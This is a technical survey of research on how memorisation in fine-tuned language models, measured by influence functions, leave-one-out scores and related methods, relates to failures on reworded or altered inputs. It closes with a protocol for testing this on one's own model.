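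The facts probably have very high memorisation scores, since the base models knew so few of them. Yet the fine-tuned models answered most of the intersection questions correctly but few of the chaining questions. A model can answer an intersection question by repeating what it memorised, because the two facts behind the question share the same answer. In a chaining question, repeating the answer to the first fact gives the wrong answer.

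The last column comes from an intervention called self-patching. While the model processes a chaining question, the researchers copy its internal state for the entity named in the question from one layer into another, then let the model finish. If the answer becomes correct, the information was already in the network but not where the model could use it. Copying states from early or late layers into the middle ones worked best. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts outside the layers that carry out multi-step reasoning. Once the model can recite a fact, its loss is nearly zero, so little gradient remains to bring the fact into the layers that need it. Bayat and colleagues explain shortcuts similarly, with early success on the training data stopping further learning.

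The patched accuracies are upper limits, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, which allows 1,296 attempts per question. Self-patching raised its chaining accuracy from 11.4% to 54.2%. Copying in the state from an unrelated question raised it to only 18.4%, but that control tried just one position per layer. Asking the 7B model to write out its reasoning in two steps raised chaining accuracy from 12.4% to 39.0% without patching, so part of the failure depends on how the model has to answer.

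Dai and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the training. They added a penalty that pulls the entity's state in the middle of the network towards its state three-quarters of the way through. Chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, while recall of the trained facts stayed at about 98%. More than four-fifths of the chaining answers were still wrong, but the improvement shows that a model can use its facts better without memorising them less.

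Thorough memorisation may even help with rewording. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise 100 invented facts about authors, with a meaningless token in place of the words that would express the relation. They then fine-tuned it for one epoch on 50 of the facts, using a single ordinary wording of the question. Accuracy on all 100 facts in new wordings depended on how long the model had spent memorising them:

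| Epochs of memorising | Accuracy with new wordings (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 35 |
| 6 | 89 |
| 10 | 98 |
| 20 | 98 |

Combining facts was harder here too. Accuracy on two-step questions was 14% without prior memorisation and after 5, 10 or 15 epochs of it, but 36% after 20 epochs. When Wu and colleagues put both facts in the prompt, the model reached 95%, so it could do the reasoning but could not reliably apply it to facts stored in its weights.

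### When a high score is a warning

A high memorisation score is a warning if the alteration makes the stored answer wrong and the model has no sound method to fall back on. It is mostly harmless if the stored answer is still right, or if the model can work out the new one. A simple calculation separates the two conditions. Let g be the chance that the model solves a puzzle by its own working, and r the chance that it mistakes an altered puzzle for the original and repeats the stored answer. If the altered puzzle is no harder than the original, then

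accuracy after rewording = r + (1 − r)g

accuracy after a change of answer = (1 − r)g

Take the earlier puzzles A and B, which models solved 95% and 20% of the time without training on them. Using those figures for g gives:

| | Reworded, r = 0 | Reworded, r = 0.5 | Answer changed, r = 0 | Answer changed, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle A (memorisation score 0.03) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
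| Puzzle B (memorisation score 0.78) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The score is high only when models trained without the puzzle tend to fail on it. Puzzle B's high score therefore correctly predicts failure when the answer changes, even if the stored answer never interferes. A developer could get much of that warning from accuracy on unseen puzzles, without attribution. The score also misses the danger in puzzle A, where the model has stored an answer it could have worked out and repeats it half the time after the puzzle is altered. To detect that, the developer has to measure the original puzzle's influence on the answer to the altered one.

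When a model relies on a shortcut, the examples with high memorisation scores may not be the ones that fail. In the example of Bayat and colleagues, the model memorises the cow on sand and classifies the cow on grass by its background. It would still be right if the cow on sand were moved to grass, but it would call the cow on grass a camel if that cow were moved to sand, even though that training example had a low memorisation score. A group of memorised exceptions to the same pattern is therefore a reason to test the examples that follow the pattern as well.

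## What experiments have found about memorisation and robustness

No published study appears to have tested whether influence scores predict which of a fine-tuned large language model's answers will fail when the input changes. The closest experiments measure memorisation in other ways, such as by what a model could do before it copied a solution, or by how long it trained. Most link more memorisation to less robustness, but several of the differences are only a few percentage points, and harder problems or longer training could partly explain them.

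### Accuracy before the model copies a solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues came closest to testing the warning on individual training examples. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, they fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each training problem came with one reference solution, which showed the working and the final answer. Several models reached near-perfect accuracy on the training problems but differed widely in their accuracy on test problems.

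The models had already differed earlier in training. On some problems, a model first found the right answer with its own working and only later copied the reference solution. On others, it went straight from wrong answers to copying. To separate these cases, Kang and colleagues defined pre-memorisation accuracy. After each epoch, they sampled solutions to every training problem and recorded the share with the right final answer. They also measured the perplexity of the reference solution, and ignored the accuracy whenever that perplexity was no higher than a threshold p:

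masked accuracy = accuracy if perplexity > p, otherwise 0

pre-memorisation accuracy at epoch m = min(highest masked accuracy in epochs 1 to m, accuracy at epoch m)

Low perplexity means that the model gives the reference solution a high probability, so the formula is right to leave those epochs out. (The paper's prose has the inequality reversed and would count a problem as memorised when its perplexity was above p.) The minimum lowers the score of a problem that the model once solved but no longer does. Here are two invented problems, with p set at 1.2:

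| | Accuracy in epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Perplexity in epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Pre-memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem C | 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | 1.9, 1.5, 1.05 | 0.7 |
| Problem D | 0.0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.9, 1.5, 1.05 | 0.1 |

The finished model always solves both problems, but it could solve only problem C before it was able to recite the solution.

Average pre-memorisation accuracy on the training set closely matched test accuracy across runs with different learning rates, numbers of epochs and amounts of data. R², the share of the variation in test accuracy that the measure accounts for, was 0.94 on GSM8K and 0.95 on MATH for Llama, and 0.97 on GSM8K and 0.88 on MATH for Gemma.

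Part of this fit comes from tuning p. For each model and dataset, Kang and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that best predicted test accuracy. With Llama on GSM8K, a value chosen using one to three training runs also gave a high R² on other runs, and a value chosen using half of the test questions worked on the other half. A developer would still need a test set to tune against and some variation in test accuracy among the runs.

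The close match makes sense, because test accuracy is also roughly the average of the second term of the memorisation score (accuracy without the example), as shown earlier. Pre-memorisation accuracy may be a low-compute estimate of that term, because it measures how well the model does on a problem after learning from the others but before memorising its solution. Subtracting it from final accuracy would then give a rough memorisation score, which is 0.3 for problem C and 0.9 for problem D. But Kang and colleagues did not compare their measure with leave-one-out scores for individual examples, and the two cannot match exactly, because the model has already trained on the problem by the time they measure its accuracy.

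They tested robustness by starting the solution with "First" or "We know that" and letting the model continue. These openings suit almost any solution but differ from the start of the reference solution, so a model that can only recite the reference solution no longer has memorised text to continue from. The two models they tested, each trained for six epochs, were almost perfect on the unaltered training problems and much worse with either opening. Accuracy fell much further on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy than on those with high pre-memorisation accuracy. They show this in plots but don't report an average drop or a correlation.

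This is good evidence that a measure taken during training can identify fragile answers. But problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy are also the ones the model finds hard. Once the new opening moves the model away from the stored solution, it has to work out the problem itself, and it often can't. The measure seems to estimate g from the earlier calculation, the chance of solving a problem without the stored answer. It does not estimate r, the chance that the model mistakes an altered problem for the original, and the test could not reveal such mistakes because the right answer never changed.

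Kang and colleagues also used the measure to choose new training data. Over five rounds, they had a GPT model reword problems whose pre-memorisation accuracy was below 0.75, then retrained on the enlarged dataset. On GSM8K, this method reached a given test accuracy with about half as many examples as adding problems at random. On the easier MATH problems, with a different model, it needed about two-thirds as many. The method also did better than two other ways of choosing difficult problems. These results show that the measure can be used to identify where a model needs more data, but the accuracy gains were on ordinary test questions, not altered ones.

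### Training for longer

Comparing examples within one model cannot fully separate memorisation from difficulty. Another approach is to change how much a model memorises and test it on the same questions. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100,000 maths problems and testing it after epochs 3 and 10.

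The later checkpoint had memorised more. An attack that uses an example's loss to guess whether it was in the training data had an AUC of 0.585 at epoch 3 and 0.722 at epoch 10, where guessing gives 0.5. Perplexity on the GSM8K test solutions was about 4.5 times as high at epoch 10, but accuracy was slightly higher too. The difference between the checkpoints appeared when Ruan and colleagues added one of four neutral preambles to the prompt, or used problems from outside the training distribution:

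| Test | Epoch 3 (%) | Epoch 10 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, unaltered | 75.6 | 76.4 | +0.8 |
| GSM8K, average with preambles | 74.1 | 72.4 | −1.7 |
| SVAMP | 77.1 | 75.3 | −1.8 |
| ASDiv | 81.7 | 79.1 | −2.6 |
| MAWPS | 89.7 | 89.6 | −0.1 |
| TabMWP | 67.1 | 63.6 | −3.5 |
| Minerva | 27.4 | 29.2 | +1.8 |
| MMLU-STEM | 17.9 | 12.0 | −5.9 |
| Average of the six other test sets | 60.2 | 58.1 | −2.1 |

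Adding a preamble lowered the epoch 3 checkpoint's score by 1.5 points on average and the epoch 10 checkpoint's by 4.0. The later checkpoint did worse with all four preambles, but the difference is modest. A gap of 1.7 points is about 22 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, and both checkpoints come from a single training run.

More than three-quarters of the net loss outside the training distribution comes from TabMWP, which asks about tables, and MMLU-STEM, which covers science and maths. Scores on the other four sets fell by only 0.7 points on average. MMLU-STEM questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Both checkpoints scored lower, which suggests that they often failed to answer in the expected format. The fall on MMLU-STEM, the largest in the table, may therefore come from a stronger tendency to answer in the training format, which is a different weakness from recalling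 stored solutions.

Ruan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the loss. Each training step makes the next token of the reference solution more likely and every alternative less likely, even when an alternative would also lead to the right answer. The model keeps one good route to the answer, so accuracy holds up, but it has fewer ways to continue if something moves it off that route. Their sampling results fit this explanation, because the epoch 3 checkpoint was more likely to produce at least one correct solution when they drew three or more per question.

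The cause is still uncertain, because seven more epochs also move the weights further from the base model, which can erode abilities that the fine-tuning data does not exercise. All the questions in the table were new to the model, so none of the failures can come from repeating a stored answer to the same question. The study therefore links memorisation to fragility in the model as a whole, not in the examples it memorised.

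Its remedies help to narrow down the cause. One changes the fine-tuning loss by multiplying each token's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to that token. A token with a probability of 0.98 then counts for only 0.02 of its usual loss, so training puts much less effort into solutions the model can already recite. Another remedy needs no further training and averages the weight changes from epochs 3 and 10:

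merged weights = base weights + ½ (change by epoch 3 + change by epoch 10)

| Training method | GSM8K (%) | Average of the six other test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, epoch 10 | 76.4 | 58.1 |
| Reweighted, epoch 10 | 76.4 | 60.9 |
| Ordinary, merged | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Reweighted, merged | 77.1 | 62.5 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they compare models trained for the same number of epochs. Reweighting left GSM8K accuracy unchanged, raised the average on the other sets by 2.8 points and cut test perplexity by more than half. This suggests that training length alone did not cause the earlier losses. But more than half of the gain in the average comes from MMLU-STEM, where the reweighted model scored 21.4%, still below chance. The comparison also uses unaltered questions, so it doesn't show whether reweighting makes a model more robust to preambles.

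Ruan and colleagues recommend that developers who keep the ordinary loss train for one to four epochs and choose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy among those with acceptable perplexity. In their LoRA run, choosing by validation accuracy alone gave epoch 9, and choosing by perplexity alone gave epoch 2. The epoch 9 checkpoint was 1.3 points better than the epoch 2 checkpoint on questions like the training data but 2.7 points worse on other questions.

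### Raising and removing memorisation directly

*Memory Dial* changes memorisation without changing the length of training. It mixes the ordinary loss with a sharpened one:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss divides the model's raw token scores by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens' raw scores differ by 0.2, the higher-scoring token is normally about 1.2 times as likely as the other, but 7.4 times as likely after the division. Training therefore produces much larger gradients wherever the right token is not yet clearly ahead, and this effect grows as α rises from 0 to 1.

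The experiments used six language models and five question-answering benchmarks. For each benchmark, 50 questions appeared repeatedly in training and 950 did not appear at all. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on the trained questions in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by between about 3 and 38 percentage points. Accuracy on the unseen questions never changed by more than 0.7 points. More memorisation therefore did not reduce accuracy on new questions of the same kind, which agrees with the GSM8K results above. (The paper gives two different baselines for GPT-2 Small on unseen ARC questions, 45.8% and 63.2%, so the exact figures need some caution.)

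For robustness, the researchers used SWAG, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four ways to continue a description. These are some of their results, averaged over three training runs:

| α | Original inputs (%) | Altered inputs (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 28.3 | 27.8 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 1.4 |

The researchers call the results inconclusive. The largest drop in accuracy is at the highest α, as predicted in the proposal, and it exceeds the variation between runs at that setting. But the drop does not grow steadily with α, and at α = 0.7 and 0.9 the models did no worse on altered inputs than on the originals. These models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing even on the original inputs, so altering the inputs could not lower their accuracy much.

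It is also unclear whether α increased memorisation on SWAG. The evidence given is that the gap in perplexity between unseen and trained examples shrank from 5.70 to 0.58, but memorisation should widen this gap by lowering perplexity on the trained examples. The SWAG result is therefore weak evidence for or against the warning. In a separate experiment with GPT-2 Small, the loss on trained examples did fall, from 2.41 to 1.74, while the loss on unseen examples stayed close to 2.6.

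Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed the parts of a trained model that it used for recitation. They used K-FAC, an approximation of curvature that influence functions also use. A small change to the weights can sharply raise the loss on a memorised example, but the direction of that change differs between examples. These directions therefore look almost flat when K-FAC averages the curvature over a large dataset, while directions that many inputs share remain curved.

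Merullo and colleagues sorted the directions in OLMo 2 7B by average curvature and removed the flattest ones from the MLP weights of three layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature in each edited matrix. The edit reduced the model's exact completion of a set of memorised pretraining passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Exact completion of famous historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the layers, fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit did some general damage.

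The effect on other tasks varied widely:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86 |
| Maths | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

A model can therefore lose most of its verbatim recall and still reason about as well as before. This agrees with the theoretical argument that a stored answer and a general method can coexist. An experiment on image classifiers supports the argument more directly. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier with random labels on 10% of its images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, it gave the random label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. For most of the randomly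 labelled images, the network was able to find the correct label, but the memorised one had overridden it.

The maths results are harder to interpret. In one problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original model but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model had memorised sums of this kind or the edit damaged a precise mechanism for addition that few other inputs use. The results on factual questions are ambiguous in the same way, because accuracy fell most on the rarest kinds of fact. Accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on questions about countries' largest cities hardly changed.

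This ambiguity also affects self-influence. The influence formula multiplies gradients by the inverse of the curvature, so the flat directions that support recitation contribute most to the score. If arithmetic uses those directions too, a sum could have high self-influence because it needs a specialised mechanism, even if the model never stored its answer. Nobody has tested this yet. The study used a pretrained model and did not measure accuracy on altered problems, so it doesn't show whether removing these directions makes a fine-tuned model more robust.

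### Tracing errors to the training data

An explanation based on memorisation should also connect a particular error to something in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tried to do this for the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. They used OLMo 2 13B because they could search an index of its pretraining text, and they compared its accuracy on ordinary problems and rarer variants. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 82.0% on the ordinary problems to 25.6% on the variants.

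That is by far the largest drop in this group of studies, but much of it is probably because the variants were harder. Li and colleagues created them by making the numbers larger, turning them into decimals or writing them in binary. One method multiplied each number by a prime between 10 and 30 and added another prime, so 20 sheep could become 13 × 20 + 17 = 277 sheep. A model with a sound method would also make more mistakes with numbers like these. On another task, accuracy was higher on the rare version. The model capitalised ordinary book titles correctly 26.7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, but 53.1% of the time when given the unusual task of capitalising the first letter of the last word.

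The STIM method gives each token in the model's reasoning three scores. For the local score, it takes the model's 20 most likely tokens at that point and counts how often each one follows the preceding words in the pretraining text. The score is the rank correlation between these counts and the model's probabilities. The other two scores use counts of how often each candidate appears together with important words, either from the question or from the model's earlier output. In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, which means the model ranked the candidates in much the same order as their frequency after those words in the pretraining text.

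Li and colleagues used one model to find the first faulty step in each wrong solution and GPT-4o to pick out the wrong tokens in that step. On ordinary GSM8K problems, the local score was the highest of the three scores for 67% of the wrong tokens. One score has to be the highest even when all three are low, so memorisation did not necessarily cause 67% of the errors.

The scores helped to locate mistakes. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random. On GSM8K the figures were 45.5% and 15.8%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Most wrong tokens in an arithmetic step are probably numbers, so choosing any number might also do well.

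Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on rare variants. Common patterns from pretraining seem to help the model when they fit the problem and mislead it otherwise. A developer would therefore need to know whether a problem was ordinary or unusual before using the scores to warn of errors.

Frequency also differs from influence, which is how the model's output depends on a training example. A frequency score only measures whether the model prefers common continuations. If the model gives "Paris" the highest probability after "The capital of France is", the correlation with frequency would be the same whether it has memorised the phrase or knows the fact. Documents without the phrase can also influence the output, as in the pretraining tests described earlier.

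A phrase that appears in 10,000 documents will have a high frequency score, but each document's memorisation score will be close to zero, as with near-duplicates. Pretraining frequency also gives no information about what a model stored during fine-tuning, which is what the proposed warning is about.

*Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) uses influence functions to detect batches of prompts that elicit insecure code. The method estimates how far a model's weights would move if it trained on its own responses, and flags batches for which the movement is unusually large. It achieves an AUC of up to 0.98 when a moderate or large share of the batch is malicious. The method tests whole batches and measures how unusual the responses are, so it doesn't show whether any one answer relies on stored examples.

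The closest precedent for the missing test comes from machine translation. Like the proposal, *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) links a leave-one-out account of memorisation with altered inputs. It connects Feldman's theory of memorisation with hallucinations under perturbation, in which a translation changes drastically when the source sentence is altered. But it studies translation models rather than fine-tuned large language models, and it identifies failures by comparing the translations before and after the alteration, without checking whether the new one is correct.

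Changing the input can also disrupt recitation of some texts more than others. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) altered the inputs to eight language models and measured how much their memorisation scores for pretraining text changed. After medium-sized alterations, the average change for Pythia 12B was 0.16 for text with little redundancy and 0.08 for highly redundant text. Two equally well memorised examples could therefore respond differently to the same alteration, which limits how well any memorisation score can predict failure by itself.

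### Why the results differ

Preambles had a much larger effect in Kang and colleagues' study than in Ruan and colleagues', although both tested models of about the same size on the same kind of maths problem. The main reason is probably that Kang's team altered training problems, for which the model had stored solutions that the changes could disrupt, while Ruan's team altered test problems, which the model had to work out with or without a preamble. An average over new questions can therefore make a model look robust even when many of its answers to familiar questions are fragile.

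The results also depend on what counts as memorised. The following table gives the scores one would expect from the definitions for three kinds of training example:

| Training example | Leave-one-out memorisation score | Pre-memorisation accuracy | Frequency of its wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem that appears once | High | Low | Low |
| Hard problem that appears in five reworded copies | Near zero | Low | Higher |
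| Easy problem with a predictable solution | Near zero | Zero if perplexity starts below p | High |

Leave-one-out gives a high score only to the hard problem that appears once, so it misses the reworded copies. Self-influence has the same weakness when a dataset contains near-duplicates, as Meeus and colleagues found. Pre-memorisation accuracy would correctly flag the reworded copies too, but it could also wrongly flag the easy problem, because stored and predictable solutions can both have low perplexity. A frequency score would be highest for the easy problem. Two research teams studying the same model could therefore pick out different examples as memorised, and disagree only for that reason about whether memorised examples are fragile.

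The type of alteration matters just as much. In theory, a stored answer does the most harm when the alteration makes that answer wrong. The preambles in the two maths studies left every answer unchanged, so they tested only the milder case, in which a model that recognises the problem can still answer correctly by repeating what it stored. The rare variants of GSM8K changed the answers but also made the arithmetic harder. The alterations to the Knights and Knaves puzzles changed the answers with less effect on difficulty, but that study's measure of memorisation is circular for this purpose, as explained earlier.

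## Running the test on your own model and acting on the result

A developer who has a fine-tuned model, its training data and a way to alter problems can run the missing test. They score each of the model's answers, then alter the problems and check whether the model fails more often on those whose original answers scored high. Even if it does, the score is worth using only if simpler predictors, such as the model's own confidence, don't predict these failures equally well, so the developer needs to measure those on the same problems.

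### A protocol for the test

1. Choose the score and its settings by how well they agree with retraining, and set the threshold for flagging an item (for example, the top 20% of scores) before altering any inputs. For training problems, the score can be self-influence. For new problems, it has to be a measure of reliance, such as the largest influence of any group of near-duplicates.
2. Run the model on the original problems, always taking the most probable next token, and keep the problems it solves.
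3. Write the same number of altered versions for each item. Include both rewordings and changes of answer, and analyse the two separately.
4. Run the model on the altered versions and record which ones it gets wrong.
5. Calculate the score's AUROC, precision and recall, with confidence intervals.
6. Repeat everything from fine-tuning onwards with several random seeds.

AUROC is the AUC described earlier, computed on failing and passing items instead of memorised and reasoned ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that fail, and recall is the share of failing items that are flagged.

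The second step matters because average accuracy hides many failures. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. The answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, but accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points because the switches in each direction largely cancelled out. Their checks on the rewordings are worth copying. The researchers discarded any version that shared at least 80% of its words with the original, then used a language model and a separate classifier to confirm that the meaning was the same.

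Mistakes in automatic marking can also look like fragility. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found that the accuracy of five small models on a science exam fell from 71–90% to 10–20% when the prompt asked for reasoning. Most of the fall occurred because their marking program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the response or the start of its last line. Reading a sample of the recorded failures would reveal an error like this.

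When failures are rare, a flag can have a good AUROC but poor precision, as *How Language Models Fail* (2026) points out. Suppose 80 of 1,000 items fail, and the flag marks 70% of the failures and 20% of the passes. It then marks 56 failures and 184 passes, a precision of 23%. Flagging items at random would give 8%, so the flag helps, but about three-quarters of its warnings are false.

The test also needs enough failures. With 1,000 items and 260 failures, an AUROC of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.02. With 100 items and 26 failures, the standard error is about 0.07, and the same result could be due to chance. Altered versions of the same problem are not independent, so a bootstrap (recalculating the result on random resamples of the data) should resample problems with all their versions.

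*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) warns that removing a few training examples can significantly change influence rankings. The rankings also vary between random seeds. The developer should therefore recompute the scores for each new model and compare them with that model's own failures.

### Predictors that the score has to beat

The model's confidence in its original answer is a strong alternative predictor of robustness. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 500 multiple-choice questions, kept the 399 it solved, and tested it on six rewritten versions of each. The model failed 193 of the 2,394 versions. They measured the margin between the model's raw score for the right answer and its score for the closest alternative on the original question. This margin alone predicted the failures with an AUROC of 0.869. A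 developer can get it with almost no extra work when running the original questions. *ProSA* (2024) had already linked higher confidence with greater robustness to rewording.

Confidence should be less useful when altering a problem changes its correct answer. A strongly memorised answer can have a large margin and still be wrong for the altered problem, so attribution is most likely to add information in these cases.

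The developer should measure confidence from token probabilities rather than by asking the model how sure it is. On a difficult exam, the models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Token probabilities depend on the text before the answer, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that changing this text can alter which answers rank as most confident. The developer should therefore fix the prompt for measuring confidence in advance too.

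The second rival is the base model's loss on the correct answer, which reflects how hard or unfamiliar the item was before fine-tuning. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, shows why this baseline is necessary. A test for memorised data often reached an AUC above 0.7 after fine-tuning, but correcting for difficulty showed that the signal came from biases already in the dataset.

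Similarity to the nearest training example is another baseline, which the developer can measure with BM25 or a text encoder. If the item is itself a training problem, the developer has to measure its similarity to the nearest other example. The baselines should also include the simple classifier that Xie and colleagues used on their puzzles, which is based on word counts and text length.

The most direct alternative is to run the altered inputs and see which fail. In *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a typical test run of an open-weight model on one benchmark took 5 to 15 minutes on a single GPU. The hundred retraining runs described earlier would take about 360 GPU-hours. Failures on one kind of alteration may also predict failures on another, and an influence score should predict them more accurately than that.

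The comparison is fair only if the altered inputs are demanding enough. Romanou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 9.4 percentage points under its worst word-level change, such as typing errors, but nothing under paraphrases written by a language model. Such paraphrases may standardise the wording and make the question easier.

### When difficulty explains the signal

*APEX* (2026) notes that examples with high memorisation scores tend to be unusual or difficult. A high score can therefore appear to predict failure only because the example is hard.

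Suppose that a model solves 1,000 items and the score flags 200 of them. After alteration, 100 of the flagged items fail (50%), compared with 160 of the 800 unflagged items (20%). This looks like good support for the warning until the developer separates hard items from easy ones:

| | Flagged items that fail | Unflagged items that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 96 of 160 (60%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
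| Easy | 4 of 40 (10%) | 64 of 640 (10%) |
| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

Among items of the same difficulty, flagged and unflagged items fail at the same rate. Flagged items fail more often overall only because 80% of them are hard, compared with 20% of the others. The flag has an AUROC of 0.62, a precision of 50% and a recall of 38%. Flagging every hard item instead would give an AUROC of 0.78, a precision of 60% and a recall of 74%, without any attribution.

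*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reports a similar result for predictors of whether AI coding agents will fail. The predictors used the record of an agent's first steps on a software problem and reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63. A difficulty score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the same problem reached 0.92. Adding a predictor's output to the difficulty score and the identity of the agent's model brought no measurable improvement in any of 18 configurations.

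A developer can run the same check by fitting a simple model, such as logistic regression, to the rival predictors, then adding the influence score and measuring how much AUROC changes on held-out items. It helps to decide beforehand how large a gain would matter. Shi and Assunção treated a change as equivalent to zero if its 90% confidence interval lay between −0.02 and 0.02.

The leave-one-out memorisation score needs a different check because, by definition, it partly measures difficulty. If the model always solves an item it trained on, the score is 1 minus the accuracy of models that did not train on that item. Grouping items by that accuracy would leave almost no variation in the score to test within each group.

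The earlier comparison of models trained with and without the original avoids this problem, because both groups attempt the same altered item. Models trained from different seeds allow a similar comparison. Whenever one model fails an altered puzzle and another solves it, the developer checks whether the original puzzle has a higher self-influence rank in the model that failed. If it does in only about half of these pairs, the score adds no information about failure beyond which item it is. The developer should also allow for differences in the models' overall accuracy. In the coding study, knowing which model had run predicted failure on the same problem better than the records of its work did.

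A score that only tracks difficulty can still be a practical warning of failures if no simpler measure tracks difficulty equally well. But it would not be evidence that stored examples cause the failures, or that removing those examples would help.

### When attribution is still worth its cost

If the developer can generate altered problems and their answers automatically, as with the logic puzzles, testing the model on them is quicker and more reliable than predicting the result with attribution. The developer rarely needs attribution for reworded problems either, because the correct answer stays the same.

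Attribution is more useful when each new answer requires expert work. A changed detail in a medical case, for example, may require a doctor to reconsider the diagnosis. Suppose experts can check 100 of the 1,000 items in the example above. They would find about 26 failures by choosing at random, about 50 by choosing from the flagged items, and about 60 by choosing from the hard items. Attribution is therefore worth using only if it improves on the difficulty ranking.

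A developer can also run a partial test without knowing the new answers. If they know that a change must alter the answer, a model that repeats the old one is wrong. This test misses other mistakes, which were the large majority for most of the models Huang and colleagues studied.

Attribution is also useful for diagnosis. Running altered inputs shows which answers fail, and influence scores then suggest which training examples to examine. Retraining without those examples can confirm the cause. A low score does not guarantee safety, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states that influence functions "do not certify robustness".

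### Inspecting and changing the training data

The first step after a high score is to read the most influential examples next to the query, which may make a wrong label or a copied answer obvious. If the examples are near-duplicates, the developer can keep one version and remove the others. The remaining version's memorisation score may then rise, but this does not mean the model has become more fragile.

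Influential examples may instead share a spurious feature. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) checked for this on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task described earlier, by training a basic classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels, so the second sentence often reveals the answer. For the logic puzzles, a developer could train a classifier on the names and role words without the statements. Accuracy above chance would indicate a cue that the puzzles should not contain.

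An alteration exposes a model's dependence on a cue only if it removes that cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on newly written sentence pairs that none of them could have seen. Some pairs followed the style of MultiNLI, while others avoided its usual cues. With all nouns removed, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the others. Keeping only nouns and verbs removed cues such as "not", and the models then kept 42–59% on the MultiNLI-style pairs and 62–74% on the others. They also found no link between robustness and whether a text had appeared in pretraining data. They studied exposure to text, not leave-one-out memorisation, but their results show that a shortcut can explain results that look like memorisation.

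If the model depends on one version of a problem, the developer can add altered versions with different correct answers. Repeating the stored answer then raises the training loss, so training favours answers that depend on the detail that changed. For the puzzle about Oliver and Jacob, the developer could add versions in which Oliver makes other statements and the roles differ. Training a second model on a copy of the dataset with the same number of randomly chosen puzzles added instead would show whether any improvement came from the choice of examples or only from the extra data.

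Another option is to change the training method. Checkpoint merging, loss reweighting and choosing new data by pre-memorisation accuracy all had some success in the maths studies, and memorisation-aware training had some success in the studies of spurious features. A lower-rank LoRA adapter may also help. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on medical texts and found that memorisation increased with LoRA rank, though more slowly at the highest ranks.

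### Predicting memorisation early and stopping sooner

You can predict some memorisation before training ends. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, paused training once the median loss had fallen by 95%. By then the model had learned the easy examples but had not yet memorised the difficult ones. They measured how well the model's internal representation of each example fitted its label, and predicted that the model would memorise the examples that fitted badly.

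Their recommended measure, pointwise sliced mutual information (PSMI), projects the representations onto many random directions. In each direction, it compares how common the example's value is among examples with the same label and among all examples:

PSMI = average over directions of log[p(value | label) / p(value)]

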